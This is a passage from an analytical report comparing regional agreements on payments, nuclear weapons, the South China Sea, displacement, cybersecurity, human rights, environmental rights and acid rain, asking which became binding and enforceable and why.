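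Phased entry has worked better for payments. Singapore linked its instant payment system with Thailand's in 2021 and Malaysia's in 2023, without waiting for a regional treaty. Gan's list of possible first projects includes digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, all of which suit small groups of willing countries. These projects could be useful to companies from 2027, but their success would be weak evidence about the harder duties, because a government gives up much less control by linking its payment system than by letting its citizens' data leave the country.

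The day after the signing, Daily Tribune's *DEFA* page reported that Philippine labour groups had criticised the lack of transparency and called for public consultations and safeguards. Their complaint was fair, because ASEAN signed a treaty on data, payments and AI before the public could read the final text, even though it had published a draft of its non-binding environmental declaration for public comment.

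## Regional security: a nuclear-free zone and an unfinished code for the South China Sea

ASEAN's members used phased entry to reach a treaty on digital trade, but the ASEAN Charter does not allow phased entry for security agreements. They still turned one security declaration, from 1971, into a treaty 24 years later. It bans nuclear weapons and provides for international inspectors. In 2002 they signed a declaration with China that they hoped would lead to a binding code of conduct for the South China Sea, but after 24 years there is still no code.

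### From neutrality to a ban on nuclear weapons

On 27 November 1971 ASEAN's five members declared in Kuala Lumpur that Southeast Asia should be a Zone of Peace, Freedom and Neutrality, free from outside interference. The declaration created no legal duties, and the Cold War made its aims unrealistic. The United States was fighting in Vietnam and had large bases in the Philippines. After Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, ASEAN spent a decade opposing the occupation.

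ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, a paper it sent to the UN in 2025, says that members seized the opportunity when the Cold War ended. The paper does not say how the end of the Cold War created that opportunity, but the dates are consistent with a link. Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia ended in 1989. American forces had left their Philippine bases by the end of 1992, so a ban on hosting foreign nuclear weapons no longer threatened an ally's bases. In 1993 members adopted a programme for carrying out the 1971 declaration. In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the global treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, made it permanent and encouraged regional zones.

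All ten Southeast Asian states signed the zone treaty in Bangkok on 15 December 1995, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which had not yet joined ASEAN. It took effect on 27 March 1997 with the seventh ratification. Only the nuclear part of the 1971 declaration became law. Neutrality remained a political aim, and a binding commitment to it would have been awkward for the Philippines and Thailand, both American allies.

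### What members promised, and who can check

The *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* bars members from developing, acquiring, possessing, stationing, transporting, testing or using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world. They must also stop other states from developing, stationing, testing or using them on members' territory. The treaty bans dumping radioactive waste at sea within the zone. The zone includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones (EEZs), the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a coastal state controls fishing, oil and gas.

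These duties are precise, but members gave up little by accepting them. All ten had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the main new restriction was on hosting another state's. Even so, members do not have to stop other states from transporting nuclear weapons through their territory. Article 7 lets each government decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft, so a member can probably receive an American warship without asking what it carries.

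The treaty's verification is stronger than anything in ASEAN's later treaties on haze and trafficking. Each member must accept full safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for clarification or request a fact-finding mission. A committee of senior officials has three weeks to reject a frivolous request, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. If it accepts the request, the committee appoints three IAEA inspectors from other countries, and the accused government must give them access to the site.

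The committee then decides whether the government has broken the treaty, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The accused government may vote at this stage, but it cannot block the decision alone. Under the ASEAN Charter, it could. If a government does not correct a breach, the foreign ministers can choose a response, including referral to the UN Security Council.

Members are not known to have used this procedure. In 2010 a defector from Myanmar's army alleged that the country was trying to develop nuclear weapons, the kind of suspicion the missions were designed for, but there is no public record of a request. ASEAN's 2025 paper on how members have carried out the treaty mentions no missions. It describes the five-year plans of action that members have adopted since 2013, which list measures they "shall endeavour to undertake".

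### The promise that no nuclear power has signed

The *1995 Protocol to the Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* is open to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. By joining, they would promise to respect the treaty and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members or anywhere within the zone.

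The United Nations' overview, *Treaty of Bangkok*, notes that the treaty goes beyond other nuclear-free zones in two ways. The zone includes EEZs and continental shelves, and the promise would also protect nuclear powers that join the protocol from one another inside the zone. If China and the United States both joined, for example, neither could fire a nuclear weapon at the other's submarines in the Philippine EEZ.

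ASEAN's paper lists three reasons why the nuclear powers have held back. States have not settled their sea boundaries in the South China Sea, so the zone's exact limits are unclear. The nuclear powers also worry about limits on the passage of nuclear-powered ships, although the treaty says it does not affect rights of passage under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Finally, the treaty would bar a submarine inside the zone from launching a nuclear weapon at a target outside it. Russia, France and the United Kingdom wanted to attach reservations, which limit what a state accepts.

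The protocol takes effect separately for each nuclear power that ratifies it, but for years ASEAN tried to get all five to join as a group without reservations, which let any one of them hold up the others. In July 2023 the foreign ministers agreed to explore letting willing powers sign individually.

Two years later Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said that China would sign once the documents were ready, that Russia was also ready and that the United States was still reviewing the treaty (Bernama, 2025). DW quoted him as saying that China would sign "without reservation". ASEAN's leaders were still inviting signatures at their first summit of 2026 (GMA News, *Southeast Asia to remain a nuclear weapon-free zone*, 2026). The foreign ministers discussed the protocol again in July, but no signature had been reported by early December 2026.

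Acharya and Boutin (1998), in *The Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone Treaty*, argued that the zone's sea coverage added a constraint on China's use of force in the South China Sea. Any such constraint is weak while China remains outside the protocol. Even if China signed, the protocol would restrict only nuclear weapons, and China presses its claims in the sea mostly with coast guard ships and water cannon.

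### The 2002 Declaration

China claims most of the South China Sea, and its claims conflict with those of Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines, Vietnam and Taiwan. In 1988, a clash with Chinese forces over a reef killed dozens of Vietnamese military personnel. ASEAN and China's *Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea* (2002) commits them to settle disputes peacefully through talks between the "sovereign states directly concerned". They also promise self-restraint, including not inhabiting uninhabited islands and reefs.

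The last paragraph commits them to work by consensus towards "a code of conduct". *Is the Time Ripe for Serious Negotiations on a Code of Conduct* (Beckman, 2016) describes this as an agreement to adopt a legally binding code, but the paragraph does not include the word "binding". ASEAN has therefore had to negotiate the code's legal status as well as its contents.

Beckman found that every party had kept the Declaration's most specific promise, not to occupy uninhabited features. The parties did much worse at keeping the vaguer promise of self-restraint. Most had done something that complicated or escalated the disputes, and China had turned the reefs it held into artificial islands several times larger than the natural islands that ASEAN claimants occupied. So a precise rule can work without legal force, though this one was fairly easy to obey. China could build on reefs it already held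 without breaking the promise, and in 2012 its ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, which the Philippines also claims, but it settled no one there.

The Philippines took China to arbitration under UNCLOS in 2013. China refused to take part and argued that the Declaration committed both countries to negotiation. The tribunal held that the Declaration was not legally binding and ruled in July 2016 that China had no historic rights to resources in the Philippines' EEZ. China still calls the ruling "illegal, null and void".

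Making the code binding therefore carries a risk for the weaker claimants. China could not use a voluntary text to keep the case out of arbitration, but a binding code with the same clause on negotiation would give it a stronger argument in a future case. Lin and Huynh (2026), in *The 2016 South China Sea Award*, say that negotiators need to clarify how the code would relate to existing rights and procedures under UNCLOS. For the Philippines, a clause that preserved access to arbitration could matter more than whether the code is binding.

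### What the negotiators still dispute

Officials first met in December 2004 to discuss carrying out the Declaration, but did not agree on guidelines until 2011, and those made joint projects voluntary. AsiaOne's *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (2026) dates the talks on a code from 2005, while Lin and Huynh date formal negotiations from 2018. In 2023 ASEAN and China agreed to finish the code within three years. They held talks at least monthly in 2026, and Fulcrum's *ASEAN's Convening Power Meets Its Delivery Test* (2026) reported that they expected to finalise it at the November summit.

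Negotiators have not settled whether the code will be legally binding. ASEAN's claimants want it to be, because the Declaration has not prevented confrontations, but some members might then have to ratify it, which could take years after signing. Negotiators also disagree about how to define sensitive terms, though diplomats have not said which ones.

Geographic scope is difficult to agree on because defining the area the code covers can imply a concession. If the Philippines agreed that the code covered waters the tribunal had treated as part of the Philippine EEZ, China could say that the Philippines had accepted that those waters were in dispute. If the code left those waters out, it would not cover some of the places where Chinese and Philippine ships confront each other.

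China also wants to limit the role of outside countries, especially the United States, which has a defence treaty with the Philippines. A 2018 draft included a Chinese proposal to let any party object to joint military exercises with countries from outside the region, which would have given China a veto over American exercises with the Philippines. It is not public whether the proposal is still in the draft.

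Enforcement may be the hardest problem. Beckman thought China unlikely to accept compulsory rulings by a court or tribunal, and asked whether a binding code that left disputes to negotiation would differ in practice from the Declaration. Lin and Huynh hope that clear procedures for communication, consultation and review could still reduce the risk of clashes. Beckman suggested extending a 2014 code for unplanned encounters between navies to coast guards, since most Chinese government ships in the area are not naval vessels. Governments could do this without settling their territorial claims.

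### What the November 2026 summits produced

Ma. Theresa Lazaro, the Philippine foreign secretary, announced on 15 November that negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 80 per cent of the draft's paragraphs. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026*, reported that they had settled one of four major issues, the code's relationship to the 2002 Declaration. The Declaration will be the code's foundation, and joint activities under the code will be voluntary. The code's legal status, scope and definitions remained open, so the 80 per cent figure overstates how close the talks were to success.

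Lazaro called this "substantial completion" and estimated that the rest would take five or six months. That may be optimistic. Ministers used similar words about the digital economy agreement almost thirteen months before they signed it, and that agreement involved no comparable territorial dispute. China's premier, Li Qiang, said the next day that China hoped for an early conclusion. Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) quoted a Chinese scholar who blamed the delay on interference by outside countries as well as differences over disputed waters.

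On 17 November the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., described a "tacit agreement" to follow the 2002 Declaration until the code is ready (Galaura, 2026, *ASEAN, China reaffirm 2002 South China Sea pact*). The parties had already undertaken to respect the Declaration when they signed it. Singapore takes over the talks as ASEAN's chair for 2027, and ASEAN now expects to finish them that year, according to CNA's *ASEAN expects South China Sea Code of Conduct negotiations to conclude* (2026).

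Some analysts were relieved that the Philippines had not rushed. Aries Arugay, of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told Cepeda that a weak code could restrict the Philippines and other claimants without really restricting China. This is plausible if they obey the code and China does not, although a signed code would give the smaller states a text to cite when China breaks it.

| | Nuclear-free zone treaty | Its protocol | 2002 Declaration | UNCLOS in the South China Sea |
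|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legally binding? | Yes, on members | Only on nuclear powers that ratify it | No | Yes, on states |
| Is it in force for those who matter most? | Yes, but no member has nuclear weapons | No | Not applicable | Yes, for China and the four ASEAN claimants |
| Is the duty precise enough to break? | Yes | Yes, apart from the zone's sea limits | Partly; the rule on uninhabited features is | Mostly |
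| Can a third party rule on a breach? | A committee of members can, with IAEA inspectors | Members can meet to decide on measures | No | Yes, with exceptions; a tribunal did in 2016 |
| Has a breach cost anyone anything? | No known breach | Not applicable | No formal cost | Criticism of China, but no formal penalty |

UNCLOS complicates the case for a binding code. China already has binding duties under it in the South China Sea, and a tribunal has ruled against China, but no body can make China comply.

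### Why only one declaration became a treaty

ASEAN's members could bind themselves on nuclear weapons because they had little to give up, but they could not bind China, a stronger outside power whose conduct in the South China Sea was the problem. The nuclear zone is a fairly good test of this explanation because the treaty for members and the protocol for nuclear powers date from the same day and cover the same weapons. Members brought the treaty into force in fifteen months, but no nuclear power has signed the protocol in almost 31 years.

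Power alone does not explain this. According to ASEAN's paper, nuclear powers have joined the protocols to the other nuclear-free zones. China, the strongest state in the region, has been among the most willing to sign the Southeast Asian one. It has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so the protocol would restrict it less than a strict South China Sea code, which would make its ships stop things they regularly do. China also accepts binding agreements with ASEAN when it expects to gain. At the November meetings, leaders announced that an upgrade to the ASEAN-China free trade agreement would take effect on 1 December 2026.

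How much a state must give up to comply seems to matter more than whether it belongs to the regional body. A state's power matters because it determines whether others can penalize it for refusing. ASEAN could keep Myanmar's generals out of its summits, but it has no comparable penalty for China. States trying to restrain frontier AI developers in more powerful countries would face the same problem.

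Other explanations are weaker. ASEAN's sensitivity about security doesn't explain why only one declaration led to a treaty, since both were about security. Existing global law made the nuclear treaty easier to agree on, as it did the trafficking convention. But China and the four ASEAN claimants are all parties to UNCLOS and still have no code. They disagree about what UNCLOS allows, whereas the NPT had already settled that Southeast Asian states would not have nuclear weapons.

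Divisions within ASEAN are harder to rule out. Lazaro attributed the delay partly to differences among its members. Some of them have overlapping claims of their own, and a strict code would limit their conduct too. The talks are closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether every member would accept a binding code if China did.

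## Africa and the Americas: conventions, a court and a slow cyber treaty

Like ASEAN, the African Union (AU) and the Organization of American States (OAS) have some members that are much richer than others and better able to carry out what they sign. Unlike ASEAN, both regions have a human rights commission and a court that can rule against governments. Comparing them with ASEAN helps to test whether its texts remain non-binding because members lack capacity or because no outside body can judge a breach.

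### Displaced people: from UN principles to the Kampala Convention

People who flee their homes but stay in their own country are not refugees in law, and they depend on a government that may have driven them out. In 1992 the UN appointed Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat, to study the problem. Deng and a group of lawyers expected governments to resist or weaken a new treaty, so they collected duties that already existed in human rights, humanitarian and refugee law into thirty Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement. Deng presented the principles, which no government had signed, to the UN in 1998.

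In December 2006, eleven countries in Africa's Great Lakes region, including Kenya, Sudan and Uganda, signed a security pact with a protocol on displacement, which took effect in 2008. Instead of drafting new rules, they made a binding promise to adopt the Guiding Principles and write them into national law. Kenya passed such a law in 2012.

The AU was meanwhile preparing a treaty for the whole continent. Its ministers had asked for "a separate legal instrument" in July 2004, according to the preamble of the AU's *Kampala Convention*, and Deng's successor, Walter Kälin, advised the drafters. The AU adopted the convention in Kampala on 23 October 2009, by which time conflict had displaced almost 12 million people in Africa. Zorzi Giustiniani's *New Hopes and Challenges for the Protection of IDPs in Africa* quotes a witness to the adoption who called it the first binding treaty on internal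 displacement for an entire continent.

The drafters copied much of the Guiding Principles' wording. According to the monitoring group AU Watch, they adopted the principles' definition of a displaced person and gave the principles the force of law. Principle 5 asks "all authorities and international actors" to respect international law so as to prevent conditions that might displace people. Article 4 of the convention, which Ethiopia's human rights commission (EHRC) reproduces in *The Right to Protection Against Arbitrary Displacement*, is almost identical, but it makes the duty binding and slightly narrower, placing it on "States Parties" and mentioning only "arbitrary" displacement.

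The convention also imposes duties that are not in the principles. Parties must pass national legislation and make arbitrary displacement a crime when it amounts to genocide, a war crime or a crime against humanity. A government that fails to help people displaced by a natural disaster owes them reparation.

The convention needed fifteen ratifications to take effect. Uganda deposited the first in March 2010 and Eswatini the fifteenth on 6 November 2012, and the convention took effect thirty days later. By July 2024, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified it and ten more had signed without ratifying (African Union, 2024). Several of the worst-affected countries joined late. Somalia deposited its ratification in 2020, Ethiopia in 2021, during the war in Tigray, and the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2022. Sudan had neither signed nor ratified, although the civil war that began there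 in April 2023 caused the world's largest displacement crisis.

Governments probably joined fairly readily because the convention mostly restated duties they already had, as ASEAN's trafficking convention did. They have been slower to carry it out. Niger passed the first African law designed to apply the whole convention in December 2018, six years after the convention took effect.

Outsiders also have little information to judge compliance by. Parties are supposed to describe what they have done in their regular reports to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the continent's human rights treaties. In October 2026 the Commission said only 14.81 per cent of states, or about eight, were up to date with their reports, according to ISHR's *ACHPR89* (2026). One commissioner said states' implementation of the treaties they have ratified "varies significantly across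 the continent".

Sudan and Kenya never joined the convention, but both have faced rulings on displacement under the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the region's general human rights treaty. In 2009 the Commission found that Sudan had violated the Charter in Darfur, partly by failing to protect people from forced displacement. The African Court ruled against Kenya in 2017 for evicting the Ogiek people from the Mau Forest, and in 2022 ordered it to pay compensation. The Charter, an older treaty with a court, has therefore done more to hold these governments to account than the specialised convention, which they could decline to join.

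### Cybersecurity: nine years to reach fifteen ratifications

The AU's treaty on cybersecurity also began with a declaration, the Oliver Tambo Declaration of 2009, in which African ministers called for a convention. A first draft followed in 2011. Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024) lists two more years of declarations and consultations, and an online petition against the draft in 2013. AU leaders adopted the text in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014.

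ASEAN chose voluntary norms for cybersecurity, whereas the AU chose a treaty with binding duties. Parties to the Malabo Convention must criminalise computer offences, adopt a national cybersecurity policy and set up an independent data protection authority. But the treaty took almost nine years after its adoption to enter into force. Senegal was the first to ratify it, more than two years after adoption. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth ratification in May 2023, and the convention took effect on 8 June, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force*.

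The AU adopted both the Kampala and Malabo conventions and required fifteen ratifications for each. Kampala reached that number in about three years and Malabo in nearly nine, so the AU's procedures cannot explain the gap.

Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) attributes the slow ratification of the Malabo Convention to its structure. The convention covers electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity in one text, while most African countries have separate laws on these subjects. They also define cybercrime differently and have different standards for evidence and for intercepting messages. A government that disliked one part of the treaty, or had no law on it yet, had a reason to put off ratifying all of it. Separate protocols might have let countries join the parts they were ready for, though the AU could then have ended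 up with three poorly ratified texts.

Governments also had alternatives to Malabo. Thirteen African countries have ratified the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and 21 had signed the new UN convention by the end of October 2025, within a week of its opening. Algeria and Nigeria led African work on the UN text without ratifying Malabo, and several African negotiators cited Malabo's weaknesses as a reason to support the UN text. It makes sense for African governments to want to cooperate with the rest of the world, since many attacks come from outside Africa. But none of the first three states to ratify the UN convention was African, so the convention could start as slowly as Malabo did.

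The states that stayed outside Malabo weaken it further. The African Union (2024) recorded 16 ratifications by July 2024, and Chatham House gave the same number in October 2025. Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified, while Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Morocco had neither signed nor ratified. Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal, which have ratified, can harmonise their laws with one another, but criminals can work from the continent's largest digital economies without involving any country that has ratified.

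In allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues that weak institutions matter more than the missing ratifications, and cites INTERPOL's Operation Serengeti 2.0. Between June and August 2025, police from 18 African countries and the United Kingdom arrested 1,209 people and recovered US$97.4 million. The operation is good evidence that police can cooperate across borders without every country being in the same treaty, but weaker evidence of lasting capacity, because it ran for only three months and relied on INTERPOL to bring the police together. Skweyiya-Gushu also reports that losses from cybercrime rose from US$192 million in 2024 to US$484 million, although some of the increase may reflect better reporting.

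A treaty can also help officials build those institutions by giving them a legal reason to ask for money and staff. Skweyiya-Gushu does not deny this, and adds that investigators need lawful powers and admissible evidence. Weak capacity seems to have caused part of the convention's long delay, since a ministry without cyber specialists will find it hard to draft the laws that ratification requires.

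Here too, enforcement has come from a court outside the specialised treaty. In 2020 a West African regional court applied human rights law to Nigeria, which had not ratified the Malabo Convention, and ruled that provisions of its Cybercrime Act could restrict free expression and privacy. Nigeria narrowed the Act's offence for online messages in 2024.

| | Guiding Principles (1998) | Kampala Convention | Malabo Convention |
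|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legally binding? | No | Yes, on states | Yes, on states |
| Is it in force for those who matter most? | Not applicable | For most, but not Sudan | No; most of the largest economies are outside |
| Is the duty precise enough to break? | Partly | Yes, on passing laws; partly on preventing displacement | Yes, on passing laws and setting up authorities |
| Can a third party rule on a breach? | No | Partly; displaced people can complain to the African Commission | No; governments settle disputes by negotiation or mediation |
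| Has a breach cost anyone anything? | No | No known cost under the convention | No known cost |

### Human rights: how a declaration gained legal effect without becoming a treaty

The conference in Bogotá that founded the OAS adopted the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man in 1948, several months before the UN's Universal Declaration. Governments kept the American Declaration out of the OAS Charter, which is a treaty, so it had no legal force. The Charter proclaimed "the fundamental rights of the individual" without listing them. Over the next four decades governments and judges linked the Declaration to the Charter.

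The first connection was the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which OAS governments created in 1959. Its 1960 statute defined human rights as those in the Declaration. In 1965 the governments allowed it to examine complaints from individuals. The Commission could then tell a government that it had violated a right in the Declaration, though only as a recommendation.

The second step was the Protocol of Buenos Aires, signed in 1967 and in force from 1970, which amended the Charter to make the Commission one of the organisation's main organs. Until then the Commission had been based on a resolution, and some governments doubted its authority. Now a treaty that OAS members had ratified gave the job of protecting human rights to a body that already used the Declaration to decide what those rights were.

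The third step came with a separate treaty, the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969, which took effect in 1978 and created the Inter-American Court. Not every OAS member joined it. In 1979 the OAS General Assembly, where every active member has a vote, approved a new statute for the Commission. The statute defined human rights as the rights in the Convention for states that had joined it, and as the rights in the Declaration for all other members. Two years later, in a case about abortion in the United States, the Commission decided that the Declaration bound the United States through the Charter, although it found no violation.

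The Court dealt with the question in Advisory Opinion OC-10/89. Colombia had asked in 1988 whether the Court could interpret the Declaration, because the Convention lets it give opinions only on the Convention itself and "other treaties" that protect human rights. The United States argued that the Declaration was a noble statement of aspirations, that it had not been drafted as a legal instrument, and that the Court had no power to interpret it.

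On 14 July 1989 the Court agreed that the Declaration was not a treaty, but held that it should judge the Declaration's status by the system as it then stood, not as it had been in 1948. The General Assembly had repeatedly described the Declaration as a source of obligations for members. The Court held that members, by accepting this practice, had agreed that the Declaration defined the human rights to which the Charter referred. Because the Charter is a treaty, the Court could interpret the Declaration whenever it needed to interpret the Charter. The Declaration had therefore gained legal effect without any government ratifying it.

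This argument's weak point is that General Assembly resolutions are generally not binding either, so the Court based part of a legal duty on texts that created none. The Court's defenders can reply that lawyers often use the parties' later practice to interpret a vague treaty, and that the United States ratified the Buenos Aires amendments. The United States answers that practice shows agreement only if governments meant to accept a legal duty, which it consistently denied doing. The dispute is therefore over whether the practice of an organisation's members can settle what a treaty means for a member that objects. The opinion is only advisory, so it could not force the United States to accept the Court's view.

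The United States still treats the Declaration as non-binding, and it signed the American Convention in 1977 but has not ratified it. Cuba rejects the Commission's authority because the OAS excluded its government in 1962.

This dispute has little practical importance in countries that have joined the Convention and accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Convention defines rights more exactly, and the Court regularly orders governments to pay compensation under it. The dispute matters for countries outside the Convention, where the Commission can only recommend. In 2001 the Commission found that the United States had violated the Declaration in sentencing Juan Raul Garza to death. A federal appeals court called the Declaration aspirational and refused to stop the execution, which took place that June.

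ASEAN's 2012 declaration has no such court or commission. The American Declaration eventually had both, but it took 41 years to gain the Court's backing, and the United States, the strongest OAS member, has never accepted the Court's position.

### Environment: the Escazú Agreement

At the UN's Rio summit in 1992, governments agreed in a non-binding declaration that people should have access to environmental information, a say in environmental decisions and access to the courts. In June 2012 ten Latin American and Caribbean governments signed a declaration promising to work towards a regional instrument on these rights. Chile and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and governments adopted a treaty on 4 March 2018 in Escazú, Costa Rica.

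The agreement needed eleven ratifications and took effect on 22 April 2021, ninety days after the eleventh. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Latin America* lists Mexico, Argentina and several small Caribbean states among the first eleven to ratify. The agreement took just under nine years to go from declaration to entry into force, slightly less time than the Malabo Convention took from adoption to entry into force.

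Its clearest duty is for governments to answer a request for environmental information within thirty working days. They must also let the public take part early in decisions on projects with significant environmental effects, and must prevent, investigate and punish attacks on environmental campaigners. It is harder to judge whether a government has met the duty to prevent attacks, because a campaigner can be killed even when the government tried to protect them.

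ECLAC, the UN regional commission that serves as the treaty's secretariat, counted 19 parties among the region's 33 countries in *COP 4 of the Escazú Agreement Approves Key Decisions* (2026). Only five of the ten governments that signed the 2012 declaration are parties (Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay). Costa Rica led the talks and signed the treaty, but its legislature shelved ratification in 2023. Signing a promise to negotiate is evidently a poor guide to whether a country will join the resulting treaty.

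Brazil and Peru, which contain the two largest parts of the Amazon rainforest, have not ratified the treaty either. Guatemala signed in 2018, and Vásquez Reyna (2026), in *Ecocidio*, attributes its failure to ratify to persistent and effective domestic opposition. Opponents in Peru's Congress argued that the treaty would threaten national sovereignty over natural resources. The text gives that argument little support, because it covers information, participation and justice and leaves decisions on projects to each government. But a mining or farming company can reasonably expect more delays and lawsuits where local people have these rights. Indonesia's plantation companies had similar reasons to resist the haze treaty.

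The Escazú Agreement's Committee to Support Implementation and Compliance can receive complaints from governments and members of the public that a party has broken the agreement. It also holds periodic dialogues with each party, and it visits a country only with that government's consent. *The Right to a Healthy Environment in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2024) describes the committee as non-judicial, non-punitive and consultative. The committee's *Cases Repository* has entries for eight countries, including Argentina, Chile and Mexico, and a separate category for urgent cases.

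Chile was the first country to go through a dialogue, in November 2024, and the Committee published its report almost a year later. Saint Lucia and Panama followed in 2025, according to ECLAC's *The Seventh Meeting of the Committee to Support Implementation and Compliance* (2025). At about three countries a year, the Committee would need more than six years to review all 19 parties once. The reviews still have some value. Chile has a national plan for carrying out the treaty with 56 general actions, and its environment ministry reports on progress each year. Ministerio del Medio Ambiente's *Reporte Anual 2025* (2026) cites the Committee's report as relevant background for that work. ASEAN's members have no comparable outside review of their environmental promises.

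An oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico shows how far practice can fall short of the Escazú Agreement. Oil began leaking from a pipeline of Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, in early February 2026 and reached more than 1,100 kilometres of coast. Fishers reported polluted nets on 1 March, but the navy did not activate the national emergency plan until 13 March. *Acuerdo de Escazú naufraga en una América Latina asediada por conflictos ambientales* (Godoy, 2026) reports that affected communities say they never received the timely information the treaty requires. It also reviews five Latin American countries and finds that none fully complied.

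One of the public's six elected representatives in the treaty's meetings reached a similar view. In Dialogue Earth's *The Escazú Agreement is a powerful promise yet to be fulfilled*, the representative sees little substantive progress and says that even many of the officials responsible for the treaty do not know about it. Funding is scarce, and the representatives are unpaid. As an advocate for the treaty, the representative has little reason to exaggerate its failures, but would have some reason to stress the gaps if seeking more money for its institutions.

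National courts have provided the firmest enforcement so far. In some countries a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of national law, so people can rely on it in a lawsuit. According to Dialogue Earth, Mexico's highest court cited Escazú in 2022 when it sided with local people who wanted to protect nearby reefs and halted a major port expansion in Veracruz. Mexico's constitution already guaranteed a right to a healthy environment, so the treaty may not have decided the case. But the judges could cite it as a legal duty, whereas Malaysian lawyers can cite ASEAN's declarations only as political promises.

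The American table separates the United States from states in the American Convention, because the Declaration has different effects for each.

| | American Declaration, for states in the Convention | American Declaration, for the United States | Escazú Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legally binding? | Yes, through the OAS Charter, according to the Court | Disputed; the Court's reasoning covers it, but it disagrees | Yes, on states that ratify |
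| Is it in force for those who matter most? | Yes | Disputed | No; Brazil and Peru are outside |
| Is the duty precise enough to break? | Partly; the Convention is more exact | Partly | Yes, on information; less so on protecting campaigners |
| Can a third party rule on a breach? | Yes, the Court, mainly under the Convention | The Commission can, but only by recommendation | A committee can review complaints; some national courts can rule |
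| Has a breach cost anyone anything? | Yes, compensation under the Convention | No formal cost | No known penalty for a government; one port project halted in Mexico |

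## Europe: acid rain and data protection

Acid rain was Europe's counterpart to haze, because pollution from one country did much of its harm in another. In the 1960s scientists began to link the acid damage in Scandinavian lakes to sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories elsewhere in Europe. Between 1979 and 1985 European governments went from a general treaty to a voluntary pledge and then to binding cuts. They took much longer over personal data, but regulators can now impose very large fines.

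### A treaty without numbers

Several governments at first doubted that sulphur could travel so far and still do damage. Isaksen (2018) recounts in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* that new studies between 1972 and 1977 produced a broader scientific consensus. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the non-binding accord on European security, called for a joint programme to monitor cross-border pollution. By 1979 governments were running one, the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP).

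In November 1979, 34 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and the European Economic Community signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. It took effect in March 1983, after 24 ratifications. Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1983), the parties "shall endeavour to limit" air pollution and, "as far as possible", gradually reduce and prevent it. The drafters added a footnote saying that the convention has no rule on liability for damage, and they left disputes to negotiation. As written, the convention was no stronger than the haze treaty.

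The convention did give EMEP a permanent role. Governments report how much sulphur they emit, and monitoring stations measure the sulphur in air and rain. Computer models combine the emissions with weather data to estimate how much of each country's sulphur lands in every other country. It is usually impossible to trace long-range pollution to a single chimney, and the convention's definition of such pollution reflects this. But Norway did not need to identify the British power station responsible if it knew roughly how much sulphur came from Britain.

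Governments run the stations and supply their own emission figures, so they could cheat. But a country that under-reported its emissions would risk a mismatch between modelled and measured pollution downwind. A 1984 protocol made EMEP's funding more secure by requiring each party to pay a fixed percentage of the costs (Aakvik and Tjøtta 2007, *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*).

### The 30 per cent club

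In 1983 the Executive Body, the yearly meeting of the convention's parties, recognised a need to cut sulphur emissions from 1980 levels by 1993 to 1995, but did not say by how much. In March 1984 Canada and nine European states met in Ottawa and pledged to cut sulphur dioxide by at least 30 per cent before 1993. Time's *A treaty to curb acid rain* reported that this "30% club" hoped to put pressure on other countries, mainly the United States. The Reagan administration replied that it could not justify the expense without more research. Its budget director put the cost of eliminating acid rain at US$21 billion.

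The club included countries that received far more sulphur than they sent, such as Norway and Sweden. West Germany's membership was more surprising, because it was a large polluter and had earlier resisted cuts. By then many Germans believed that acid rain was slowly killing a third of their forests. The forests mostly survived, but the fear of losing them made sulphur a domestic issue as well as a complaint from abroad.

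A conference in Munich that June asked the Executive Body to prepare a specific agreement as its highest priority. On 8 July 1985, sixteen months after the Ottawa meeting, governments opened a protocol for signature in Helsinki. Hansard (1985) lists 21 signatories. The protocol's key article obliges each party to cut its sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993 (United Nations, *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution*, 1987). The protocol took effect in September 1987, after sixteen ratifications.

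The wording on fluxes let a country as large as the Soviet Union comply by sending less sulphur across its borders, even if its total emissions did not fall. Otherwise the duty was precise. Parties had to report their emissions every year and explain how they calculated them, and EMEP had to supply its own estimates of what crossed each border. But the protocol did not provide for a court or penalties.

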